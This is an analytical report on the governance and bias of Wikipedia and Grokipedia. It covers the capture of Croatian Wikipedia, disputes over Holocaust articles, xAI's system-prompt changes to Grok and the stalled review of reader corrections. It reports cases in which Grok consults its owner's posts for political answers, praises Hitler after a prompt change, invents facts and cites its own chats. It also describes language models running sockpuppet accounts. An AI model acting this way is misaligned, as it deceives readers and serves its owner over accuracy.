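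The study also found that, with the other factors held constant, articles with more editors tended to have lower grades. Grades tended to be higher when the editors disagreed with each other.

### How a few friends ran Croatian Wikipedia

Croatian Wikipedia shows what can happen when one side removes the other. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled it and presented a far-right version of history. One example is its article on Jasenovac, a camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave the low death tolls of known deniers the same weight as historians' estimates.

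Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2024), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, interviewed 15 people, including editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions. Their account of the takeover goes roughly like this:

1. The founders became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them.
2. For a time, one of the newcomers was practically the only active bureaucrat, and promotion came to depend on friendship with the core group.
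3. Two of the group's allies became checkusers. A steward told the researchers that one of them later invented technical evidence to try to clear one of the group's leading members of abuse.
4. The group settled its positions in private chats on Discord and Telegram, then presented them on Wikipedia as agreed.
5. Administrators blocked their critics. One blocked an editor for pointing out the far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech.

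The edition had no written procedure for removing an administrator and no policy on when to block somebody. One editor compared the administrators to "medieval lords".

Serbian Wikipedia had a similar number of readers and plenty of nationalist visitors, yet no group captured it. A founder recalled that anyone could become an administrator after editing for a month and a bureaucrat after two. This brought in people with different politics, and one editor described the split between liberals and right-wingers as about even. Editors also wrote rules for electing and dismissing administrators, and they barred new accounts from voting, which made it harder to rig elections with sockpuppets. Fifteen interviews can't prove that these differences decided the outcome, and Serbian Wikipedia also had more editors. But the differences fit the finding that disagreement helps when there are rules to contain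 it.

Much of the Croatian Wikipedia takeover happened in public, yet the group behind it stayed in charge until about 2020. Editors had been complaining since about 2007, and news stories began in 2010. In September 2013 the daily *Jutarnji list* put the problem on its front page. Two days later the education minister told students to avoid the site, according to Wikipedia's article on the Croatian edition.

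Volunteers eventually removed the group that had taken over Croatian Wikipedia. In November 2020, a discussion open to editors of every Wikipedia project banned the group's leader, an administrator called Kubura, who had used what one participant called an "army of socks" (extra accounts run by the same person). The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* credits the Wikimedia Foundation with the ban. But *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) reports that the foundation only began planning its investigation during that discussion, and that the outside expert it hired started work the following February.

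The expert's report, published anonymously in June 2021, called the takeover "project capture". It said the group was apparently made up of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". It also blamed the 2003 decision to give Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian separate editions, because speakers of the three can understand one another and in a shared edition might have had to argue on the same pages. The report recommended choosing administrators jointly and considering reuniting the editions, and warned that the banned administrators could return under new names. A foundation manager admitted to Smallbones that his organisation hadn't adequately understood some of the risks.

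The foundation's restraint normally protects articles from interference by their host, but in this case it also protected the people who had taken them over. Evidence of the takeover was public for years. Global volunteer discussions should have dealt with it but repeatedly failed to, and nobody else had a clear duty to act.

### The Holocaust in Poland

The English edition is much harder to take over, and nobody has controlled it the way Kubura's group controlled the Croatian one. But Grabowski and Klein argue that a small group can still dominate one subject. Chapman University's *Exposing the Holocaust Lies on the Dark Side of Wikipedia* (2023) describes how Klein came across the problem when she joined an argument over whether the historian Jan Gross was a reliable source. Gross wrote a well-known book about the murder of the Jews of Jedwabne by their Polish neighbours in 1941.

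Grabowski and Klein spent two years examining 25 articles and nearly 300 talk pages, noticeboards and other back pages. They concluded that eleven editors, not all active at the same time, had played down Polish antisemitism, exaggerated Polish help for Jews, blamed Jews for their own persecution and inflated Jewish collaboration with the Nazis. Some of these editors had together written 67 percent of the article on the history of Jews in Poland.

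Many of the errors were hard to spot. One article said the Germans had executed "thousands" of Poles solely for saving Jews, and cited a book by Richard Lukas that collects survivors' testimonies. Research from the 1980s and 1990s put the figure at about 800, and later work has lowered it. A reader who followed the footnote would have found a real book from a university press, so verifiability alone did not protect against such errors.

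Two of the accused, known as Piotrus and Volunteer Marek, replied at length that Grabowski and Klein had made mistakes and left out important evidence. Nathan TeBlunthuis weighed these replies in his part of *"Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the Holocaust" in Poland* (TeBlunthuis, Konieczny and Bayer, 2023), a review in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, *The Signpost*. He agreed that the historians had overlooked good work by the accused, some of which removed distortions, and had miscounted academic citations to Lukas, but he thought these errors were small compared with the evidence. In the comments, another volunteer defended Lukas by noting that the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum lists his books in its bibliographies, and others answered that listing a book doesn't mean recommending it.

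The dispute lasted so long partly because Wikipedia's administrators deal with misconduct and leave disagreements over content to other editors. They often dismissed complaints about the group as content disputes. Three earlier reports had led to arbitration cases, and some to topic bans, which the committee later reversed. Statements to the committee also had strict word limits, which favoured whoever had the simpler story. Grabowski and Klein needed about 50 pages to explain what was wrong.

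The committee opened a new case in March 2023 because of their study. The case led to sanctions against editors but did not correct any articles. In May the committee barred two of the accused editors from the subject, along with one of their opponents, whom it found uncivil. According to JTA, all three could appeal after a year. The committee also blocked a third accused editor as a sockpuppet of a fourth, so two of the eleven names belonged to one person.

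*History, propaganda and censorship* (Bri, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023) reports that Klein said the arbitrators had "zero content expertise" and should have asked historians for help. Lukas was also unhappy, because volunteers had changed his biography after the study came out. As the case was ending, a party to it removed a sentence from the biography about criticism of Lukas's books. Another volunteer saw the edit in the page's history and pointed it out publicly.

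Klein's suggestion makes sense, since somebody who knows the literature could have settled several of these arguments in an afternoon. But a panel of historians chosen for their qualifications could end up with the same bias as the editors it was meant to check. Poland's state historical institute employs more than 400 people with doctorates and, by Grabowski and Klein's account, has a clear agenda of defending the country's reputation. Outside specialists would probably be more useful as advisers who publish their reasons than as judges.

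### Has one political side captured it?

Larry Sanger makes the broader charge that people with one outlook have taken over the whole English edition. He posted nine proposals in September 2025. One would allow competing articles, but most concern power. He wants to end decisions by consensus, which he says lets the winners of an argument pretend that everyone agreed. He also wants to abolish lists of disfavoured sources, restore the original neutrality policy and repeal the rule that lets editors ignore rules. His other proposals are to name the site's most powerful volunteers, let the public rate articles, stop indefinite blocks and create an elected legislature.

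Several studies support a milder version of the charge, including Greenstein and Zhu's comparison with *Britannica*. Shi and colleagues found that as an article gained editors, their average political position moved towards the centre. In a 2024 study for the conservative Manhattan Institute, David Rozado used a language model to judge the tone of passages about public figures and found a mild to moderate tendency to describe people on the right more negatively.

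Tone is difficult to interpret, because an article about a politician convicted of fraud should be more negative than one about a politician who wasn't. The news outlets that Wikipedia cites are better evidence. Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza found a moderate but systematic preference for liberal outlets, even after allowing for factual reliability. This counts against the explanation that Wikipedia favours liberal outlets only because conservative ones are less accurate, although the reliability ratings are themselves a matter of judgement.

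McGrady thinks unreliable right-wing sources appear more often on Wikipedia's list because people try to use them more often, not because there are more of them. Like Yasseri, he also says that an encyclopedia that summarises universities and the press will look biased to anyone who thinks those sources are biased. This fairly describes how the slant gets in, but it doesn't show that the slant is harmless. Neither the studies nor McGrady's arguments suggest that a small group directs it, as one did in Croatia. Volunteers who share a background and read the same sources can produce a slant without planning to, and removing a few of them wouldn't fix it.

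Republicans in Congress have looked for an organised effort to manipulate Wikipedia. James Comer and Nancy Mace opened a House inquiry in August 2025, and Senator Ted Cruz sent questions to the Wikimedia Foundation. DiResta writes that the three have demanded the names of Wikipedia's volunteer arbitrators and hinted that "taxpayer-funded academics" secretly steer articles. She compares the pressure to complaints in 2016 that Facebook's list of trending topics was biased against conservatives. Unlike Wikipedia's owner, Facebook had a team of curators it could dismiss. It replaced them with an algorithm, which filled the list with conspiracy stories.

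There is a reasonable case for publicly naming powerful volunteers. Croatian Wikipedia had fake accounts and, reportedly, fabricated evidence, and public names would have made both riskier. But naming people also exposes them to harassment, which is presumably why the report on Croatian Wikipedia was published anonymously. Editors who write about violent groups or governments have even more to fear. A trusted person could privately confirm that powerful accounts belong to different people, which would deal with sockpuppets without giving politicians a list of editors' names.

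### Governments and courts

Governments can put pressure on the Wikimedia Foundation because it has an address and a bank account. Turkey blocked every edition of Wikipedia in April 2017, after the foundation refused to remove passages linking the Turkish state to militants in Syria. The foundation never removed them, and Turkey restored access in January 2020, after its constitutional court had ruled against the block.

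In 2024 the Indian news agency ANI sued the Wikimedia Foundation over a Wikipedia article reporting accusations that the agency had acted as a propaganda tool for the government. The Delhi High Court ordered the foundation to disclose details about the volunteers who had edited the article, and later to take down a separate article about the lawsuit. The foundation complied with the takedown order while it appealed, and India's Supreme Court overturned that order in May 2025. In Britain, the foundation said in 2023 that it wouldn't check readers' ages under a planned online safety law. In August 2025 it lost a court challenge to rules under the resulting act that it fears could undermine volunteers' anonymity.

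The foundation's record of outside pressure has gaps. European privacy law sometimes requires search engines to hide Wikipedia pages from their results, and the foundation used to publish the notices it received about this. In 2023, a volunteer commenting on Bri and colleagues' article asked why the latest notices on the foundation's site dated from 2019. Changes to articles are public, but editors depend on the foundation to tell them about demands sent to its lawyers.

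### Text written by AI

Wikipedia's volunteers have also had to set rules for AI-generated text. In August 2025 they agreed that administrators could delete a new page at once if it plainly came from a language model and nobody had checked it. The signs include sentences addressed to the chatbot's user and references to works that don't exist. The March 2026 ban on generating or rewriting article content with language models went further. McGrady, writing between these two decisions, said that volunteers also objected to AI illustrations and to chatbot-written arguments on talk pages, and that people who used them risked being banned. He called this attitude "something of an allergy" and thought it was increasingly for the better, though Wikipedia might miss out on some useful tools.

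Talk pages may need more protection from language models than articles do, although most of the concern is about invented facts. Editors seeking consensus assume that ten accounts making ten arguments are ten people. The Croatian group had to write its sockpuppets' comments itself, whereas a language model could give each account its own style, interests and patience. Checkusers could still compare network addresses, but these are fairly easy to disguise.

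The rules will also become harder to enforce as models improve, because careful users will leave fewer signs of using them. Only 42 people voted on the March ban, which covers more than seven million articles. The result was lopsided enough that a larger vote would probably have gone the same way, but a determined group of thirty could strongly influence a rule that attracted less attention.

### What open editing depends on

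To resist takeover by a small group, an article needs several editors who don't answer to the same person or share the same aims. Wikipedia has many thousands of editors, but an article on a wartime camp may have three, and a small language edition may have a few dozen in total. On Azerbaijani Wikipedia, editors reported abusive blocks, decisions made in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups, and distorted articles about the Armenian genocide, according to Kharazian and colleagues. Volunteers removed one administrator in 2019, but a steward acknowledged that the wider problems remained.

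Public edit histories don't prevent a small group from taking over, but they make it possible to prove that one has. Grabowski and Klein could work out each editor's share of an article and date the tunnel claim to the minute without asking anyone's permission, because the people they accused couldn't alter the record. Private chats leave no public record, which is presumably one reason people use them.

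The owner also has to stay out of the articles. If the Wikimedia Foundation had rewritten the articles on Croatian history, it might have improved them, but governments and donors would have learned that they could persuade it to rewrite others. Croatian Wikipedia lacked an outside body that could remove administrators who broke the rules without taking over the writing. Once the administrators were gone, volunteers began correcting the articles, and some editors who had left came back to help.

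## Does Grokipedia favour its owner's views?

Grokipedia's articles on politics lean further right than Wikipedia's, and reporters who read its first articles about Elon Musk and his companies found them unusually favourable. This is good evidence of a slant, but much weaker evidence that Musk ordered one, because Grok wrote the articles out of public view, under instructions that xAI hasn't published.

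### Three ways a slant could get in

The most obvious way Grokipedia could come to favour its owner's views is through the owner's instructions. xAI could, for example, tell Grok to distrust certain newspapers or give more room to critics of a policy.

Training is less exact. A model absorbs attitudes from the text it learns from, and the company later rewards some answers over others. Grok could therefore lean one way on tariffs even if nobody at xAI had thought about the tariffs article. Tests of Grok's leanings have produced conflicting results. The test Yasseri cited put it slightly to the left, while in another, mentioned in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, it was the only right-leaning model out of eight.

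Sources can slant an article even when the instructions are fair and the model has no leaning. DiResta traced the false claim about her team censoring tweets to Mike Benz, who had worked briefly at the State Department. The writer Michael Shellenberger then put it in written testimony to Congress. A model that gives extra weight to official records would find the claim there, where it looked much more authoritative than it was. Grok also connected her team with Twitter's handling of a story about Hunter Biden's laptop. DiResta says even the testimony didn't allege this, so Grok seems to have added that error itself.

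The three causes can also work together. An instruction to distrust newspapers changes which sources Grok uses, and a model trained to respect its maker might search for his opinions.

### What Grok rewrote, and what it cited

Triedman and Mantzarlis's comparison of about 884,000 articles from Grokipedia's launch is still the widest. They found 42 citations of Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, and 34 of the conspiracy site InfoWars, while the English Wikipedia cited neither. The Stormfront citations made headlines, but they were roughly one in a million.

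More importantly, sources rated reliable make up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's. Sources that Wikipedia's volunteers consider "generally reliable" account for 12.7 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7 percent of Grokipedia's, while "generally unreliable" sources account for 2.9 percent of Wikipedia's and 5.4 percent of Grokipedia's. Sanger would object that the volunteers' list is itself biased, so Triedman and Mantzarlis also used reliability scores that other researchers had compiled from several sets of expert ratings. By these scores, 27.4 percent of Wikipedia's citations fall in the upper range, compared with 21.3 percent of Grokipedia's. Neither method covers most of the sites cited.

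The difference was largest in articles without a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia. Of these, 11.7 percent cited at least one site that Wikipedia had blacklisted, compared with 0.9 percent of their Wikipedia counterparts. Longer articles have more chances to include a bad source, but length alone is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold gap.

Triedman and Mantzarlis also looked at 2,056 articles on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial. About 93 percent lacked the notice, compared with 44 percent of all Grokipedia articles. In a random sample, Grok had mostly kept Wikipedia's text on technology and sport, and had more often replaced it on politics, history, religion and people's lives. It had also replaced many of the articles rated highest for quality, which suggests that xAI was not only trying to improve weak ones.

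Some of Grokipedia's sources came from Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to Grok conversations that users had shared on X. Grokipedia cited one of them for a claim near the top of its article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. The user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok had called the results "some solid, some speculative". A later study found 269 citations of Grokipedia itself in 29 of 1,000 articles. Grokipedia can therefore cite an opinion that Grok acquired in training as if it came from an independent source.

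The most cautious evidence on political sourcing comes from *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025), which matched 17,790 of the 20,000 most-edited English Wikipedia pages with Grokipedia articles. The study combined several measures of similarity into one score, which split the articles into two groups, one close to Wikipedia and the other quite different. It then gave each article a political score from −1 (left) to +1 (right), based on the news outlets the article cited.

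The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in May 2026. *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources* (Dolan, 2026) reports that about 66 percent of the articles were in the heavily rewritten group. Overall, the two encyclopedias' news sources had a similar political leaning. News sources shifted to the right in rewritten articles on sensitive subjects such as religion, history, literature and art, but even the rewritten articles drew mostly on left-leaning outlets. The method scores the outlet rather than the individual piece, so a conservative column in a liberal newspaper counts as liberal.

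*Epistemic Substitution* compared the types of sources cited by Grokipedia and Wikipedia. Its October 2026 version covers 1,000 of the most-revised articles, using Grokipedia's text as it stood that September. Academic work made up about 27 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 10 percent of Grokipedia's. Posts on social networks, forums and personal blogs made up nearly five times as large a share of citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, and publications from think tanks and campaigning organisations almost three times as large a share. An AI model classified the citations, and a second model gave the same classification for 82 percent of a test sample.

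This is compatible with the earlier finding that academic sites appear far more often in Grokipedia's top 100 than in Wikipedia's, because that finding came from counting websites, whereas *Epistemic Substitution* classified the works themselves. Wikipedia's editors cite many scholarly books, often through Google Books or with no link at all, and a count of academic websites doesn't include them.

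Grok also makes plain mistakes, some of which look like bias. Tuquero found that the article on the Canadian singer Feist matched Wikipedia's except for a claim that her father had died in May 2021, which cited an article from 2017. Nobody would suspect a political motive for that error. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, the reporter Charlie Savage (2026) describes a false passage about an accusation that he had quoted selectively. Its dates were impossible because the plea agreement involved did not exist until 19 August 2020. This error is more damaging, but the same careless invention could explain it.

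### More citations, or fewer?

Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia. Yasseri and Mohammadi found that it has fewer references for its length, 20.8 per thousand words compared with Wikipedia's 35.0. Both findings can be true because, at launch, most Grokipedia articles were much longer than Wikipedia's.

Suppose that Wikipedia always has 30 citations per thousand words and Grokipedia always has 20. The table applies those invented rates to a short article and a long one.

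| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Short article: length | 500 words | 2,000 words |
| Short article: citations | 15 | 40 |
| Long article: length | 10,000 words | 12,000 words |
| Long article: citations | 300 | 240 |

Grokipedia's short article has more than twice as many citations as Wikipedia's, although it has fewer per word. Its long article has fewer citations than Wikipedia's, because the extra 2,000 words don't make up for the lower rate. At these rates, a Grokipedia article has to be one and a half times as long as Wikipedia's to have as many citations.

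The real figures show the same pattern. Most encyclopedia articles are short, and Grok made many of them far longer, so the site's total rose. The most-revised Wikipedia pages are already long. In *Epistemic Substitution*'s sample, Grokipedia's articles were only about 16 percent longer than Wikipedia's and averaged fewer citations (257, compared with 337).

Citation density is the more useful number for a reader who wants to check a particular claim, because it gives a rough idea of how much text there is between citations. It doesn't show whether the cited source supports the claim.

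### Politicians on the left and right

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* examined whether articles treat politicians differently depending on their parties' ideas. It covered 1,394 members of governments around the world and used experts' ratings of their parties. Four AI models, including Grok, judged each article's neutrality. On average, they rated 39 percent of Grokipedia's articles and 30 percent of Wikipedia's as biased, mostly in the politician's favour.

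Grokipedia's articles were warmer towards politicians from economically right-wing parties and cooler towards those from parties that support gay rights. Wikipedia's were warmer towards supporters of gay rights and immigration. Party ideology explained about 22 percent of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings, compared with 6 percent in Wikipedia's.

Even Grok rated Grokipedia as slightly more biased than Wikipedia, though by the smallest margin of the four judges. The judges differed a lot in strictness, with Claude rating a quarter of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87 percent, and nobody has compared their ratings with human ones. Still, all four rated Grokipedia as the more biased encyclopedia. The pattern fits Musk's politics, but it also fits the politics of many other people.

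*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) came closer to testing for the owner's influence. It compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of up to 1,614 American politicians in February and November 2026. For each sentence, software estimated the probability that the author supported conservatives and the probability that the author supported liberals. An article's lean was the average difference between these two probabilities.

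For example, Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion in 2019. Wikipedia and Grokipedia both report the signing, but Grokipedia begins its sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". That phrase alone raised the software's estimate of the probability that the author was a conservative from almost zero to almost one. This also shows a weakness of the method, since the phrase may simply describe DeWine's position.

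In February, 89 percent of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Democrats' biographies showed little difference in slant on average, with 53 percent leaning further right on Grokipedia. The average differences were almost identical for the same people in November, so they persisted through the apparent mass rewrite in March.

Koch and Posztos then used voting records in Congress, which place politicians on a scale from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). The shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia followed a simple line:

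shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A Democrat at −0.5 moves left by about 0.05, and a Republican at +0.5 moves right by about 0.18. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party, perhaps because Grok writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. Their conclusion is mostly correct, but the shift is larger for Republicans, and the formula would also move a politician exactly in the middle to the right, by 0.067.

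The final comparison tested whether Grokipedia gave extra help to politicians whom Musk had supported. His political group, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 Republicans in the sample. Their biographies moved right by 0.172 on average, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference of 0.016 is too small to distinguish from chance.

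The result counts against crude favouritism. It rules out a bonus for Republicans backed by America PAC of more than half the shift other Republicans got, but the groups were small, so a smaller bonus could have gone unnoticed. America PAC also presumably spent its money where it might affect election outcomes, not on the people Musk likes best. Articles about his friends, his business rivals and politicians he has quarrelled with would be a better test.

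### Articles about Musk

Evidence on how Grokipedia covers Musk comes mainly from reporters who read the launch version. NBC News reported that its article on him left out the gesture he made on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, which many people took for a Nazi salute. Wikipedia's article included it. Time magazine wrote that Grokipedia sometimes described Musk "in rapturous terms" and played down or omitted several controversies. Futurism, a technology site, reported that the article on Tesla's Cybertruck promoted the vehicle and criticised the press for its coverage.

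Few conservatives have a personal interest in the Cybertruck's reputation, so these examples are more direct evidence of bias towards the owner. But reporters chose these articles because they expected to find a problem, and xAI has since shortened or rewritten many of them. Favourable coverage of Musk would show favouritism only if it were more favourable than what Grok writes about everyone else, and nobody seems to have systematically compared his coverage with that of similar people. If Koch and Posztos are right that Grok writes in the voice of its subject's supporters, its articles on Jeff Bezos and his rocket company should be flattering too. Adair complained that his own article read like a résumé, which suggests that Grok may flatter its subjects in general.

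At launch, Grokipedia also cited Musk's own X account 186 times, compared with 49 times on Wikipedia. Grokipedia's article on Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, stressed criticism of his record as chief prosecutor during the grooming-gang scandals. Musk had publicly attacked Starmer over the same scandals.

In January 2026 the US government released another batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The next day, the Columbia Journalism Review reports, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him. The magazine cites this as an example of the risk of relying on the site. A careful editor would have waited, because it takes a long search to confirm that a name appears nowhere in such a large release. The proposal favoured the owner, but it doesn't show that he or anyone else at xAI asked for it. Grok was by then suggesting most of the changes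 to Grokipedia, and it may have taken the claim from Musk's defenders on X.

Musk's decision to delay the launch is better evidence that he took part in editing. In October 2025 he postponed version 0.1 because, he said, it needed more work to "purge out the propaganda". So Musk, or staff reporting to him, judged the politics of the text before publication and held it back for changes. He didn't publish the earlier draft or a list of what xAI removed. The changes could have removed errors copied from Wikipedia, accurate statements that Musk disliked, or both.

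### What xAI did to Grok

The changes to the Grok chatbot are much better documented. In July 2025 a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). The new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's favourite concerns.

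The New York Times then tested whether this was part of a pattern. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from a University of Chicago research centre under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. An instruction to "be politically incorrect" moved answers to the right, particularly on government and the economy.

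By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, but about a third had moved left, mostly on social questions such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData, 2025). Musk was still complaining that month that Grok was too "woke", so although he could clearly change its answers, he couldn't get exactly the ones he wanted.

xAI has given its own explanations for several incidents that year:

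- **February 2025.** Users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said a new employee had added it without permission, and the company removed it.
- **May 2025.** Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. It promised to publish the chatbot's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees changing them without review.
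- **Early July 2025.** New instructions told Grok to assume that some media information was biased, as Fortune (2025) reported. Within days it was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a code update that had been live for 16 hours, which it said was separate from the language model itself.
- **Mid-July 2025.** Users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, looked up Musk's posts before answering political questions, even when they hadn't mentioned him. AiNews' *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* reports that the behaviour disappeared after a change to the published prompt. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, and so had searched for those of its company or owner.

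In these accounts xAI blames an employee, a piece of code or the model's own reasoning, and never an order from Musk. Outsiders can't check most of these claims, but the explanation for Grok 4 is plausible. If a model can identify its owner and tends to match his views, its Grokipedia articles could favour Musk without anyone instructing it to.

The published prompts are useful, but they are for the chatbot, not Grokipedia. In October 2026, *Epistemic Substitution* still found too little public documentation of Grokipedia's writing instructions, searches and choice of sources to explain its results. When NBC News and The Guardian asked xAI about the encyclopedia in 2025, they received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

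A few traces of Grok's instructions appear in the articles. Jason Koebler of the technology site 404 Media found pages containing the words "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki", which suggests that somebody told Grok not to cite Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis's count supports this. Only about one Grokipedia citation in 100,000 led to Wikipedia or its sister sites, although more than half of the articles openly adapted Wikipedia's text.

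### How one instruction reaches millions of articles

xAI hasn't described its procedure in detail, but applying a new instruction to the whole encyclopedia would need only a few steps:

1. Somebody at the company edits the instructions once.
2. A program sends Grok each article's title and current text, with the new instructions attached.
3. Grok searches for sources and writes a new version.
4. Grok checks that version.
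5. The site replaces the old text.

Only the first step needs a person, so no editor has to agree to the change. The program repeats the other steps for each article, and the mass rewrite of March 2026 suggests that xAI can process a large part of the encyclopedia this way.

An instruction to assume that newspapers are biased could affect articles on strikes, vaccines, court cases and car recalls. Each might change by only a phrase, like the one about DeWine, and every sentence could still be accurate. A fact-checker checking them one at a time might find nothing to correct, because the slant would show only across many articles.

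The person who edits the instructions may not foresee the effects. The change that xAI called unauthorized in May 2025 concerned one political topic but also affected answers about other subjects, which made it easy to notice. A mild instruction that worked as intended would attract much less attention.

### The case for Grokipedia

Musk's supporters can fairly object to using Wikipedia as the standard. Wikipedia leans moderately left, so a text somewhat to its right may be closer to the centre. Most of these studies measure only how much the two encyclopedias differ, so they can't show which is nearer the truth.

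Much of Grokipedia's content is also the same as Wikipedia's. Hadad and colleagues mapped who supports or opposes whom in articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. More than three-quarters of the people and organisations had much the same position in both encyclopedias. An owner who wanted to turn Wikipedia into propaganda would presumably have changed more.

Grok also sometimes improves on the original Wikipedia article. Triedman and Mantzarlis preferred its account of the Canadian actress Ellen David's career because Wikipedia had listed her films in one very long sentence. Adair valued the criticism of his work that Grok had added. Voters may also want to know how Starmer performed as a prosecutor, regardless of Musk's opinion of him.

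Adding criticism makes an encyclopedia fairer only if it is applied to everyone. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grok had put controversies in the introduction to its article on Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman. Hadad and colleagues found more praise and less emphasis on conflict in the introductions to articles on Donald Trump, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth and Marjorie Taylor Greene. These are striking cases from the launch version rather than averages, but they fit the later finding in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* that a politician's ideology affects the tone of articles more in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia.

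### How to tell the causes apart

Comparing finished texts can't establish intent, because different causes can produce the same sentence. Grok might call DeWine a pro-life advocate because xAI instructed it to emphasise beliefs, because it learned the phrase in training, or because it drew on his campaign website. Yasseri and Mohammadi suspected that the rightward shift on contested subjects came from a decision by Grokipedia's creators, but acknowledged they couldn't check this without the prompts.

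An experiment could separate the causes by having a model write the same articles many times and changing one thing at a time.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference would point to |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt: Grokipedia's real one, then a plain request for a neutral article | The model and its sources | The owner's instructions |
| The model: Grok, then another company's | The prompt and the sources | Training |
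| The sources: Grok's own search, then a fixed set chosen by outsiders | The model and the prompt | Choice of sources |

The subjects should include Musk, Tesla and SpaceX, alongside comparable people and firms with no connection to him. Each version would need several runs because a model's output varies from run to run, and the judges shouldn't know which version they are reading. The experiment should try all eight combinations, because an instruction to distrust newspapers may have a large effect when Grok can search for itself but none when the sources are fixed.

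The New York Times did something close to the prompt comparison when it replayed old system prompts. Outsiders could already run rough versions of the other two comparisons by paying to use Grok and its competitors and giving each the same documents. The prompt comparison would also need the instructions Grokipedia actually uses, including past versions, which only xAI can provide.

Even a clear result about what an instruction did wouldn't show why somebody wrote it. If xAI did tell Grok not to cite Wikipedia, it may have wanted to hide how much it had copied, or it may have been following the ordinary rule that one encyclopedia shouldn't use another as its source. To tell which, an investigator would need the staff messages about the change and the name of the person who asked for it.

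## Can readers check and correct an AI encyclopedia?

A woman who finds a false sentence about herself in Grokipedia needs a way to report it, an answer, and a way to confirm next month that the correction is still there. She doesn't need to know whether the error came from Musk's instructions, Grok's training or a bad source. For about six months after the launch, Grok usually answered such reports quickly. It then answered none for five months, and some of its earlier decisions changed in the public log.

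Outsiders have not always been able to watch the process. In November 2025 PolitiFact found no feature that let readers see past edits. A few weeks later Robert Hart of The Verge, in *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, described a counter showing 22,319 approved edits, with no way to see which pages they were on or who had suggested them. By January 2026 a public page was streaming suggestions and decisions as they happened. According to DiResta and Robertson, archived copies show that the stream worked on 12 January and returned an error on 5 March.

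### What the Tow Center counted

The Tow Center copied that stream while it was running. According to the figures CJR published from it, Grok made three-quarters of the suggestions, and it accepted about two-thirds of its own and 70 percent of people's. At those rates, 1,000 suggestions would lead to 500 accepted changes from Grok and 175 from people, so about 74 percent of the accepted changes would have started with Grok. This estimate is rough because the acceptance rates may cover a longer period than the figure for Grok's share of suggestions.

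Acceptance rates don't show whether the decisions were right. The logged suggestions included genuine corrections, spam, vandalism and attempts to slant articles politically, so a good reviewer would reject some of them. The difference between 67 and 70 percent is also hard to interpret, because Grok's suggestions often came from the day's news on X, while people were asking for other things. To find out how often Grok's decisions are right, someone would have to check a random sample of them against good sources.

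The early median of about three minutes per decision is excellent for simple corrections, such as a wrong date of death. That is long enough for a model to run several searches, but too short for anyone to telephone the person concerned or visit a library. The median also does not show how long the slowest decisions take or how many suggestions never receive one.

### The months without decisions

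In the summer of 2026 one of the two researchers noticed suggestions that had been waiting for more than six weeks. DiResta and Robertson first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they suggested an edit on an uncontroversial subject. SpaceX had gone public on 12 June, but Grokipedia's article on the company didn't mention it. Other users had been suggesting the same addition since 13 June, and none had received an answer.

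They then looked for the site's most popular pages, where activity seemed most likely. Grokipedia publishes no ranking, but its search box lists the most-viewed articles containing the word a reader types. They searched for the 10,000 most common words in article titles and obtained more than 300,000 pages. In the sample, 34,519 pages had at least one suggested edit, with 225,496 suggestions in total. Grok had not accepted or rejected any of them in the previous three months.

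Reviews of suggestions for the ChatGPT article stopped abruptly. Grok approved 12 suggestions on 24 April, the day they were submitted, but made no decision on any submitted later. Reviews had also stalled on the largest political articles, for both American parties, and on the article about a second-division football club, where avoiding controversy wouldn't explain the delay.

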